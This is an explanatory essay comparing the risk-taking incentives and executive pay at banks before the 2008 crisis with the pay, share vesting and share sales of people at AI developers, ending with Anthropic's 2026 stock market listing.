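# Private gains and public losses: the pre-2008 banks as a comparison for AI developers

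## What the comparison between banks and AI developers claims

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks earned steady profits on investments that rarely lost money. When those investments did fail, they failed together, and governments spent public money to keep the banks from collapsing. Some politicians, economists and campaigners now see a similar position among AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them). They argue that the developers and their investors collect the gains if things go well, while other people bear the losses if things go badly. They usually shorten this complaint to "private gains, public losses".

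### The crisis of 2008

The 2008 crisis began with American home loans. In the early 2000s, lenders often sold the mortgages they made to banks. The banks pooled thousands of these loans, and investors bought claims on the pool's monthly payments, called mortgage-backed securities. Because the lender earned its fee when it made the loan and passed on the risk of default, it had little reason to be selective about borrowers. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, describes lenders giving loans to people who plainly did not earn enough to repay them.

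Banks then pooled the securities a second time and cut the new pool into layers, called collateralised debt obligations or CDOs. Losses fall on the bottom layer first and reach the top layer, which has the best credit rating, only after the layers beneath it are wiped out. According to *The Great Game Will Never End*, a journal article on the crisis, the largest losses came at the banks that had assembled the CDOs, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and at companies that had guaranteed them, such as the insurer AIG. These firms had trusted their own models and kept exposure to the top layers, which were supposedly the safest.

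The banks also had little money to absorb losses. A bank funds itself partly with its owners' money, called capital, and mostly with borrowed money. Capital takes losses first. Social Europe's *The unfulfilled promises of financial regulation* calls bank capital before 2008 "an extremely low base". If a bank has 3 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of assets, a 3 percent fall in the value of those assets wipes out the owners' money, and lenders who expect this withdraw their money early.

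In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed much of the country's mortgage debt. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, found no rescuer and collapsed on 15 September. Prospect's *A good crisis gone to waste* dates the turmoil from that day. The Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. In a February 2010 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Economist Joseph Stiglitz on Obama's Stimulus Plan, Debt, Climate Change*, Stiglitz put the AIG rescue at $180 billion, which is roughly what the government committed rather than its final loss. In October 2008 Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue programme, of which the Treasury paid out about $440 billion. Britain carried out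 its own rescues, and Bhardwaj's *If the AI bubble does burst* gives their official public cost as £23 billion.

Besides funding the rescues, the public lost jobs. In the same interview, Stiglitz said that US unemployment was almost ten percent and that more than one in six Americans who wanted full-time work could not find it. Few of them can have had any say in what Lehman or AIG bought.

### How a bad bet can look good to a bank

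A small calculation shows how this can happen without anybody behaving irrationally. The numbers are invented. Suppose a bank puts 3 dollars of its owners' money and 97 dollars of borrowed money into a position that earns 1 dollar in a normal year, and suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that it loses 60 dollars instead. That is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. On average the position loses money:

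0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22 dollars a year.

The owners face a different sum. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company and nothing beyond it, stops their loss at 3 dollars:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = +0.92 dollars a year.

So the owners want the position, and everyone taken together would be better off without it.

The other 57 dollars of the loss falls first on the bank's lenders. If they expect to bear it, they will ask for about 1.14 dollars a year in extra interest (0.02 × 57), and the position will no longer be worth holding. The market ordinarily restrains a reckless bank this way, but the restraint fails when lenders expect the state to step in, because they then have no reason to charge for the risk. The bank takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Stiglitz (2010), in *'Freefall' Excerpt*,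 wrote that the US government had become the "bearer of risk of last resort", and that firms with enough size or political influence would count on it from then on.

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor are paid for bearing it. A factory worker who loses her job in the recession after a bank failure bears such a cost. Skin in the game is a personal share in the losses that one's own decisions cause. A banker whose savings are in bank shares that he cannot sell has much more of it than one who takes his bonus in cash each December.

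Tail risks are also hard to see from the inside. The imaginary bank above has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without the big loss, and during those years its position would look the same as a safe one. Expert analysis may not help much either. In a hostile review of Stiglitz's book *Freefall*, the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) points out that Stiglitz co-wrote a 2002 report for Fannie Mae, commissioned by the company, that put the risk of its failure at "extremely small". Fannie Mae failed six years later. One failure does not refute a small probability, but it suggests that such an estimate should give little comfort when the possible loss is huge.

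### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the comparison has four premises:

1. The gains are private and come early.
2. The loss is rare and very large.
3. The people who choose the risk bear little of the loss.
4. The public bears the rest.

The conclusion is that the decision-makers will take more risk than is good for everyone. If *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of the disaster, *L* the whole loss and *k* the part that falls on the decision-makers, they come out ahead on average whenever (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pk*. Society does so only when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*. The difference between the two tests is *p*(*L* − *k*), the expected loss that the decision-makers can ignore. This holds even if *p* is low and nobody is wicked. The loss *k* includes anything the decision-makers would mind losing, such as money, reputation, liberty or life.

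For an AI developer, the first premise would have to mean that founders, staff and investors can turn success into money they keep before anyone knows how the risky part turns out. A high valuation that vanishes along with the company would not count. The slogan also leaves out public gains. If customers and the wider public get large benefits from AI that the developer cannot charge for, society's *g* is bigger than the developer's, which is a reason to take more risk than the developer would choose alone. The critics' case therefore holds only if the losses the developer does not bear outweigh the benefits it cannot charge for.

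The second premise holds only if a very bad outcome is possible and years of uneventful operation are weak evidence of how likely it is. Bank supervisors could study earlier crashes, but there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, so the premise is harder to confirm or dismiss for AI than for banks.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires only that executives and owners lose little compared with the total damage. In banking, the usual evidence is pay. Stiglitz wrote in Mother Jones' *Moral Bankruptcy* (2010) that bankers knew, or should have known, that heavy borrowing exposed their banks to large losses, and that they knew their contracts protected their bonuses from those losses. The AI version needs similar evidence, either about how people at AI developers earn their money or about how much the company would owe to those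 it harmed.

The history of the CDOs fits this premise poorly. One would not expect a bank that knowingly shifts risk onto the public to keep so much of it on its own books, yet Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS did. If they sincerely trusted their models, then error did some of the damage, and a larger personal stake does not by itself correct a false belief. One reply is that the bank and the banker are different parties, since the traders had already collected their bonuses while the bank still held the CDOs. Another is that people check their models harder when their own money depends on the result. Both replies seem partly right, but the worry still applies to AI, because a developer that is sincerely and wrongly convinced its systems are safe will not become careful merely because it has more to lose.

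Under the fourth premise, the public might bear the loss in several ways, and the relevant one depends on the kind of loss the critic means.

### Two losses under one slogan

The slogan "private gains and public losses" conflates two different events. The first is an investment loss. The AI boom ends, AI developers cannot repay what they have borrowed or justify what investors paid, and the government rescues them. The developers' owners and lenders lose money, and the loss becomes public if taxpayers cover it. The second is third-party harm, in which an AI system does serious damage to people outside the company and its customers, for instance through a cyberattack on a power grid.

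Open Markets Institute means the first when it describes future requests for rescue as attempts to "make others absorb the losses from their dubious gamble". Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, is mostly concerned with the second. In PoliticsHome's *We are ignoring all the warnings about AI*, she recalls that after 2008 the gains stayed private while the public bore the losses, and accuses a handful of companies of building AI systems "with no regard for the damage that could follow". Her examples include chatbots that give children illegal advice, biased algorithms and the taking of creative work. But she doesn't keep the two entirely separate, since the same article cites an investor's prediction that at least one leading AI company will fail.

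A company's ruin and harm to the public are easy to conflate because one event caused both in 2008. The fall in mortgage securities ruined the banks and, through the recession, hurt millions of bystanders. An AI bust could do similar economic damage. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports a June 2026 warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that disappointing returns could bring "a protracted investment bust" with effects across the financial system. But an AI system could also cause a catastrophe without any bust, even while its developer is highly profitable.

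The two fears rest on nearly opposite expectations about the technology. Open Markets Institute expects a crash because it thinks the promised AI revolution will come late or never. People who fear a catastrophe usually worry that the systems will become very capable. A person can hold both views, since a mediocre system can do harm if enough people rely on it, and a disaster could itself start a crash. But a critic who asserts both without qualification should explain how they fit together.

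The premises also hold to different degrees for each kind of loss. For investment losses, a bust may not be rare, since the Bank for International Settlements names canals, railways and the internet as earlier booms that ended in a reversal of investment and a recession. The owners would also bear losses, because shareholders lose first unless they have already sold. The complaint about unfair incentives therefore depends heavily on the prospect of a rescue. A government that could credibly promise never to provide one would make the complaint much weaker, though it would not prevent the recession.

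The same promise would do very little about third-party harm, because the victims bear the loss when it happens, whether or not the state spends anything. The bank's lenders could in principle have charged 1.14 dollars for the danger, but a hospital that loses its records in an AI-enabled attack never negotiated terms with the developer and had no price to raise. In this respect third-party harm is a purer externality than the bubble, and the four premises fit it more closely, provided that the harm is a real possibility and the company could not or would not pay for it.

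### Where the comparison comes from

The slogan is much older than the crisis. In 1962 the American writer Michael Harrington used the phrase "socialism for the rich and free enterprise for the poor" in *The Other America*, crediting the housing expert Charles Abrams. By November 2007 the economist Nouriel Roubini was attacking public support for the mortgage lender Countrywide under the heading "Privatize profits and socialize losses". In a New York Times article against the Obama administration's bank plan, quoted in Commonweal, Stiglitz condemned "the privatizing of gains and the socializing of losses". In a 2010 essay for Mother Jones, he called the result "an ersatz capitalism, socializing losses as we privatize gains", and Open Markets Institute put a version of that sentence at the head of its report on AI.

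One well-known statement of the comparison comes from an April 2019 TED talk by the entrepreneur and author Rob Reid, *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity*. Reid argued that society cannot ask a tiny group of experts both to contain a dangerous technology and to exploit it. Society had tried that with finance, he said, and the experts cut corners, kept the gains and left everyone else with "the $22 trillion bill". Writers on AI have since borrowed the passage. The sum is about thirty times the US rescue programme, so it presumably counts lost output and wealth along with public spending. Reid feared an engineered virus, so his version of the comparison concerns harm to third parties.

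The comparison reached AI policy through the issue of supervision. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a newspaper column recalled the light-touch supervision of banks before the crash. That supervision was one of several causes of the crash. Full Fact's *Did badly-regulated bankers cause the recession?* quotes the British Academy's letter to Queen Elizabeth II on the causes of the crisis, in which the Academy acknowledged that "General pressure was for more lax regulation". In the same letter, the Academy also blamed poorly understood financial instruments, psychological factors and a failure to grasp the system as a whole.

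Since 2025 politicians have mostly used the comparison to talk about investment losses. At a House subcommittee hearing on chatbots on 18 November 2025 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Innovation with Integrity*, 2025), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that if the bubble popped, "we should not be entertaining a bailout", Common Dreams reported. Quartz called her the first prominent Democrat to publicly oppose a rescue of AI firms. That month, OpenAI's finance chief had floated a federal "backstop" and then retreated. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also pressed the issue by letter. *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, an essay from Time, draws a more practical lesson from 2008. It argues that governments should prepare for an AI crash beforehand, because officials had worried about housing for months and still had few plans ready when the 2008 crash came. This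 advice would apply even if AI developers' incentives were sound.

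## How bankers were paid for taking on rare, large losses

The claim that bankers bore little of the loss they risked rests mostly on how banks paid them. Before 2008, a trader at a large bank typically received a salary and a yearly bonus that depended on the profit his desk reported that year and could be several times larger than the salary. Senior executives received similar bonuses, along with shares and share options. Rewarding each year's results is reasonable for most work, but it works badly for investments whose profits arrive every year and whose losses arrive once in a decade or two.

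### A yearly bonus on a rare loss

The simplest such investment is insurance against a disaster. A bank promises to cover an investor's losses if a company fails to repay its bonds, and the investor pays the bank a premium each year. In most years the company pays what it owes. The bank books the premium as profit, and in December it pays the trader who made the deal a share of that profit in cash. If the company defaults six years later, the bank must pay far more than it collected. By then the trader has had five bonuses, and he may well have moved to another bank and left the position to a successor. If he is still there, he gets no bonus for the year of the default and may lose his job, but he keeps the earlier bonuses.

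Many investments follow this pattern but aren't called insurance. The top layer of a CDO paid slightly more interest than a government bond nearly every year and lost heavily only if house prices fell across the whole country. A bank that held this layer was in effect selling insurance against a nationwide housing crash.

Suppose that a trader runs a $1 billion position that earns $30 million in a good year and has a 5 percent chance, each year, of losing everything. (These numbers are invented too.) On average the bank loses money on it:

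0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −21.5 million dollars a year.

The bank pays the trader 10 percent of the profit in each good year, which is $3 million, and nothing in the year of the loss, when the position ends. His chance of five good years in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Over five years he will have an average of 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵ = 4.3 good years, and so earn about $12.9 million in bonuses on average. The bank's expected profits over the same period are about $129 million, and its expected loss is about $226 million, which is the 22.6 percent chance of a disaster multiplied by $1 billion. This leaves the bank with an average net loss of about $97 million before bonuses. If the disaster comes in the fifth year, the trader has already received $12 million and the bank has lost $880 million before bonuses.

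Selling this insurance would break even for the bank if it earned about $52.6 million in a good year, and would be a good business at $60 million. But the trader also does well at $30 million. If he insists on $60 million and loses the customer to a rival who asks for half as much, he earns no bonus, so competition between traders pushes the price of the insurance below its cost.

The trader's manager will find it hard to catch the mistake from results alone, because 14 years must pass before the loss is more likely than not to have happened. A modest personal stake wouldn't change the trader's mind either. A disaster would have to cost him $57 million, or 19 good years' bonuses, to make the position unattractive to him, and few traders have that much to lose.

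In this example, an employee gains at the expense of others, including the bank's owners, who would forbid the position if they understood it. In the earlier example, the owners, with only 3 dollars of their own in every 100, gained from the bad bet. Both conflicts can exist in the same bank, and much of the argument about bankers' pay comes from treating them as the same conflict.

### Rajan's warning in 2005

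Raghuram Rajan, then the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described the employee's side of this problem in August 2005, three years before the crash. He was speaking at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) began with the bank managers of the 1950s and 1960s. They drew largely fixed salaries, faced little competition, and knew that nervous depositors might withdraw their money if the bank looked badly run. They were extremely cautious because they had little to gain from a bold investment and a good deal to lose.

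By 2005 people had moved much of their savings into investment funds, pension funds and insurance companies. The managers of these institutions earned more when their returns beat those of competitors and when their funds grew. Funds grew quickly after a good year because investors chased high returns. They shrank more slowly after a bad year because investors took time to leave. Managers therefore gained more pay from a good year than they lost from a bad one, which encouraged them to take risks.

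It also encourages managers to take risks that investors cannot see. Investors know that a manager can raise returns by gambling, so they compare him with others who hold similar investments. He can still come out ahead by adding a hidden risk, and the easiest risk to hide from people who read periodic reports is one that almost never shows up in them. Rajan called this hidden tail risk. His main example was the insurers and pension funds that had begun to sell guarantees against companies defaulting. He also pointed to hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy or institutional investors) that traded on small differences between bond prices. From 1990 to 1997, these funds' worst monthly loss was 2.58 percent on average. In September and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, they lost more than 6 percent each month.

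Managers also had an incentive to herd. A manager who buys what everyone else buys will not fall behind his peers, and his clients will usually forgive a loss that other managers suffered too. Rajan thought that herding was especially dangerous when combined with the risk of rare, large losses, because it drives prices away from what the assets are worth and so makes a sudden fall more likely. If a hundred traders each run a separate 5 percent risk of failing in a given year, about five fail each year and the banks can budget for that. If all hundred run the same risk, none fail in most years, but they all fail together in about one year in twenty.

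Rajan's paper only partly supports the common reading of it as a prediction of 2008. He wrote mainly about investment managers, and said bank managers' pay was less tightly tied to returns, though competition had affected it. He thought financial development had, on balance, made the world much better off, and that the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had grown but was still small. He did not estimate how large the distortions were. But he doubted that banks had become safer, because they sold the ordinary risks they created and kept the most complicated ones, a pattern that fits the CDO losses of 2008 rather well.

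The conference was partly a tribute to Alan Greenspan, the departing chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Rajan's argument conflicted with Greenspan's approach. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He argued from what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which placed great trust in private interest and technological change. Rajan had suggested finding some market-friendly way to make managers keep their own money at stake, as investors often required of fund managers. He did not propose going back to fixed salaries. Many bank chief executives already had large fortunes in their banks' shares, and this later became the strongest argument against blaming their pay.

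### Why a good record proves so little

Rajan's account does not settle whether investors could prevent hidden tail risk by writing a better contract. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young studied this question for hedge funds, which usually charge 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of any return above a benchmark. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), they proved that a manager with no skill can, with a calculable probability, imitate any skilled manager's record without knowing how the skilled manager achieved it.

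A fund manager can appear to beat safe bonds without adding any value. Suppose he has $100 and wants to beat them by 10 percent this year. He promises to pay buyers a total of $110 if the stock market falls below some low level by a certain date, and he picks the level so that they will pay him $10 for the promise. He now holds $110, exactly enough to honour it. If the market stays above that level, he keeps the money and reports a 10 percent gain on top of the interest. If the market falls below it, the buyers take everything and the fund is finished. At a fair price, the chance of such a fall is about 1 in 11, so the average outcome is (10/11) × $110 = $100, the amount he started with.

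He can repeat this every year. If he wants to multiply the fund by *x*₁ in the first year, *x*₂ in the second and so on, on top of the benchmark's return, he succeeds with a probability of at least 1/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × …). His chance of beating the benchmark by 10 percent a year for ten years is therefore at least 38.6 percent. Until the fund collapses, nobody can tell his record from that of someone who really beats the market by 10 percent a year.

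Under the theorem's second part, if the contract never makes the manager pay anything back, the impostor's expected fee is at least as large, relative to the returns he can be expected to deliver, as the skilled manager's. So no fee without penalties will attract skilled managers and deter impostors. The skilled manager still earns more in total, because his fund really grows. Foster and Young calculated that with $100 million to start, safe bonds at 5 percent and the usual fees, he would earn over $80 million in ten years, while the impostor could expect a little over $40 million.

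Penalties do not solve the problem either, because a deposit big enough to keep the impostor out also keeps the skilled manager out. Suppose that the manager must hand over a deposit *d* for each dollar in the fund, which he forfeits if the fund fails. Let *f* be his fee for each dollar and *P* the factor by which a skilled manager would multiply money over the fund's life. The impostor compares the fee with the deposit he will probably lose, while the skilled manager compares it with what he could have earned by investing the deposit himself. Either one gains from running the fund only if *f* is greater than *d*(*P* − 1).

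The proof depends on several assumptions. Investors judge the manager by his returns and cannot see what he holds. He can sell options at a fair price, in a market that follows the standard pricing model and on average grows faster than safe bonds. The skilled manager beats the benchmark every year, which no one does in practice, although Foster and Young extend the result to returns that vary but never fall below the benchmark. Finally, the impostor cares only about his average earnings. This last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because an impostor who dislikes risk could reduce it by setting up several funds that gamble separately.

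The first assumption matters most for banks. A hedge fund's clients often cannot see its positions, but a bank can inspect its traders' positions at any time. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that postponing bonuses and clawbacks (taking back pay already received) will not stop the gaming unless the managers' positions are visible. A bank therefore has a remedy that hedge fund investors often lack, but it works only if the inspectors can recognise a tail risk, and the banks thought their own CDOs were safe even though they could inspect them.

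### What the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out

Showing in theory that a pay scheme rewards hidden risk does not prove that bankers made money this way. After Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, many commentators thought it was clear that the firms' leaders had not. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, held 10.8 million shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak in February 2007 and became worthless. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares that had once been worth $963 million. The commentators argued that people who lost that much could not have been gambling with other people's money and must have failed to see the danger.

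Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this story against the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. They took the five executives whose pay each firm had to disclose in 2007 and followed them from 2000 to 2008. They added up cash bonuses, the proceeds of selling shares and options minus what the executives had spent on buying them, and the value of the remaining holdings after the collapse. They then compared this total with the value of the executives' holdings at the start of 2000. They left out salaries and generally counted an executive's pay as zero for any year in which the filings did not disclose it, so the totals are probably too low.

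| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (millions of 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds of share and option sales | 1,106 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

The top executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. Both teams made large net gains, while shareholders who had held their shares since 2000 lost most of their money. No executive had to return a bonus. Bear Stearns had justified its bonuses for 2006 by pointing to record earnings and a 37 percent rise in its share price. Lehman paid bonuses for 2007 in part for "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls", and filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

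Most of the money came from selling shares, and bonuses made up less than a quarter of the total at either firm. Selling shares every year creates much the same incentive as a yearly bonus, because an executive who plans to sell this year gains from anything that raises this year's share price, even if it makes a disaster more likely later. Both firms made executives wait about five years before selling shares awarded to them. But the executives had served long enough that an older batch became available to sell each year, and each team sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than it still held in 2008.

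Individual gains varied widely within these totals. Fuld took out $523 million, having started with holdings worth $301 million. Cayne took out $388 million but had started with $360 million, so he gained only about $28 million over nine years at Bear Stearns, apart from his salary. He is therefore a poor example of an executive who got rich by ruining his bank, although he did far better than his shareholders.

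The executives would have earned something at a cautious bank too, and part of a Wall Street bonus was arguably salary under another name, so their total gain over nine years overstates what they gained by taking risks. The filings cannot show how much more the executives could expect to earn from the risky course than from the cautious one. Bebchuk and colleagues claim that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, but say explicitly that they have not established that this incentive affected any decision.

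### The banks whose chief executives had the most to lose

Two collapsed firms aren't enough to show whether pay made the difference, because there are no survivors to compare them with. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) began with 98 US banks and other lenders, including the big investment banks, with combined assets of $12.3 trillion at the end of 2006. They had complete figures on the chief executive's pay and holdings for 95 of these. They looked at each bank's profits and at how its shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

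Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that the banks whose chief executives had the most at stake came through the crisis best. This is evidence against the idea that bankers took reckless risks because they had too little to lose. Their main measure of a chief executive's stake was the number of dollars he or she gained or lost when the bank's share price moved, and banks where this stake was larger did worse. In the revised paper, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) report that a stake one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between banks) was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (the year's profit as a percentage of the owners' money) 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger part of their pay in cash bonuses, did no worse than others.

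The evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives held larger stakes is weaker than the finding that they did no better. In the 2009 version, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no statistically significant link with share returns when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, or when they compared whole groups of banks with large and small stakes. Cause may also have run partly the other way. Shares in a bank that had grown fast on mortgage lending were worth more at the end of 2006, so its chief executive had more at stake because of the risks the bank had already taken. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allow for each bank's share performance in 2006, but not for the whole boom.

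The average chief executive in the sample held shares worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006 and had lost $31.5 million on them by the end of 2008. The median loss was much smaller, $5.1 million, because a few very large holdings raised the average. Most of the executives could have sold their shares, but in nearly every quarter of 2007 and 2008 the chief executives sold less than 2 percent of their holdings on average. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found none who had hedged against a fall in the share price. They concluded that the executives had not seen the crisis coming, and that pay "cannot be blamed for the credit crisis".

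### How both findings can be true

*CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012) describes a debate between the two sides on a World Bank blog in early 2012. Stulz argued that chief executives had strong incentives to serve their shareholders, so bad incentives could not have caused the crisis. Bebchuk replied that the size of an executive's shareholding was the wrong test. He faulted executive pay for rewarding short-term results and for taking only shareholders' interests into account. Most readers who voted sided with Bebchuk.

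Bebchuk and Stulz disagree partly because Bebchuk counts the money executives had already taken out, while Stulz counts what they still held. Fuld took out $523 million and also lost $931 million on paper. But the paper loss overstates what the risks cost him. Lehman's share price roughly quadrupled between 2000 and early 2007, and if some of that rise came from the risks Lehman was taking, then at a more cautious bank he would never have had some of the fortune he lost.

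Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether bank chief executives' financial interests were aligned with those of their shareholders, and found that they mostly were. But a bet that is bad for society as a whole can still be good for a bank's shareholders, and an executive who owns many shares has the same reason to favor it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research suggesting that tying pay more closely to the share price may make the whole financial system more dangerous. Their finding that banks with more closely aligned chief executives did no better, and perhaps worse, is therefore roughly what one would expect if the public carried part of the risk.

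Making a trader hold his bank's shares is therefore only a partial fix. It gives him a reason to avoid positions that hurt the bank's owners, such as the $1 billion position above, but not positions that benefit the owners at the public's expense. It may even make him more willing to take those.

The same evidence also fits a simpler reading, that bankers misjudged the risk. They kept shares they could have sold, and Bebchuk and colleagues agree that this shows they did not expect a collapse in 2007 or 2008. It is weaker evidence that they saw no danger at all. A share that gains 15 percent in nineteen years out of twenty and becomes worthless in the other still returns about 9 percent a year on average, so someone who knew of a 5 percent chance of ruin each year might reasonably keep some, though it would be unwise to keep most of a fortune in it. Fuld and Cayne each had around a billion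 dollars in a single firm. *Paid to Fail*, a newspaper article by Bebchuk and colleagues about their study, cites the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy, who described its executives deliberately taking greater risks and borrowing much more. They could have done that while badly underestimating the risks.

Later statistical work has not settled the matter. Luo and Song studied 242 banks and found that those whose chief executives held more options they were free to exercise took more risk in the crisis, performed worse and were more likely to fail. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had found no harm from options, but they measured how much the options gained when the share price became more volatile, while Luo and Song measured what the options were worth. Because the answer depends so much on the measure, neither result deserves much confidence. If every large bank paid for short-term results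 in much the same way, comparing banks would in any case reveal little about the harm this did.

These studies also leave out the people in the trader example, the thousands of traders and mortgage specialists who chose the positions. Bebchuk and colleagues followed the top five executives at each firm, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied chief executives and, in the revised paper, the next four highest-paid executives. Most traders and mortgage specialists had far less of their wealth in their bank's shares than its chief executive did. The argument that yearly bonuses led them to take tail risks rests more on the incentives in their contracts than on data about what they did.

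Bad incentives and honest error may also be parts of the same explanation. Foster and Young point out that it hardly matters to investors whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in his own skill, since the returns and fees look the same. Suppose a hundred traders take the $1 billion position because they honestly think it is safe, while a few colleagues judge it correctly and stay away. If the risks are independent, about 77 of the traders will have perfect records after five years. The bank will probably promote them and give them more money to manage, while their careful colleagues will have made smaller profits and may have left. A bank could therefore fill its senior posts with people who underestimate the risk of disaster, even if none of them had ever changed a decision for the sake of a bonus.

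## How people at AI developers are paid and when they can sell

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers made most of their money by selling shares in the years before their firms collapsed. People at AI developers also hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, but until recently those at OpenAI and Anthropic could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale. That changed for Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when it became the first frontier AI company to list on a stock exchange, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

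### Salaries, shares and vesting

A researcher at an AI developer usually earns a salary and a grant of shares. The grant may be options, which give her the right to buy shares later at a price set at the time of the grant, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later. She earns the shares by staying at the company, which is called vesting, and normally loses the unvested part if she leaves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives a typical schedule. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, got options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each as a hiring grant in 2024. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

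Salary is a small part of top executives' pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and received stock units and options then worth about $13.3 million. The 1.7 million stock units alone would be worth about $190 million at the share price of 1 December 2026. They vest over time and only once the registration for the stock market listing has taken effect, conditions unrelated to safety.

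Amodei and his six co-founders own far more in shares from earlier years. According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each holds about 240 million shares, and together they own roughly 10 percent of the company.

Outside investors gain when the share price rises. Those who joined Anthropic's last private funding round, in May and June 2026, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. On 1 December the shares closed at $110.76, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a report on the German site AktienCheck. Two of the biggest investors, Alphabet and Amazon, also earn money by selling Anthropic computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values Alphabet's stake at about $149 billion and Amazon's at about $159 billion at the listing price. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal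 report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. Alphabet and Amazon will receive this money even if the shares fall, as long as Anthropic can pay its bills.

### Cash before the harm would show

Staff of a private company can turn shares into cash when the company buys them back or invites outside investors to buy them. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a sale the company arranged, at a price that valued it at $500 billion. Anthropic bought back some shares in June 2025 and paid Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, $1.15 million each.

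OpenAI has not yet gone public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would do so in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Anthropic's offering came first, with 980 million shares priced at $83 each, of which existing holders sold 23,648,646 (Anthropic, 2026). That is exactly seven times 3,378,378, the number each co-founder had planned to sell, so each received about $280 million before fees and tax. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the total at $1.96 billion.

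The shares closed at about $97 on their first day, fell below their $83 IPO price on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), and recovered a week later. On 27 November, Rao sold 830,000 shares for $75.2 million, having bought them that day for about $1.1 million. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that he sold 29 percent of the shares he held directly, but the sale amounted to only about 6 percent of the options he received on joining.

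A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, limits further sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days in advance, and many must do so 60 days in advance. The founders must wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they may sell up to 29 percent of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can generally sell the rest after the third-quarter results or after 365 days.

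Anthropic and OpenAI have both given dates for the kind of AI system that worries them most, though neither has named a year in which it expects a catastrophe. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target of March 2028 for an AI system that can do research on its own.

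| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI's staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists, its founders sell about $280 million each, and its staff may sell 10 percent |
| Late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI |
| By mid-May 2027 | Anthropic's founders may sell up to 29 percent |
| 2027 | OpenAI expects to be ready to list |
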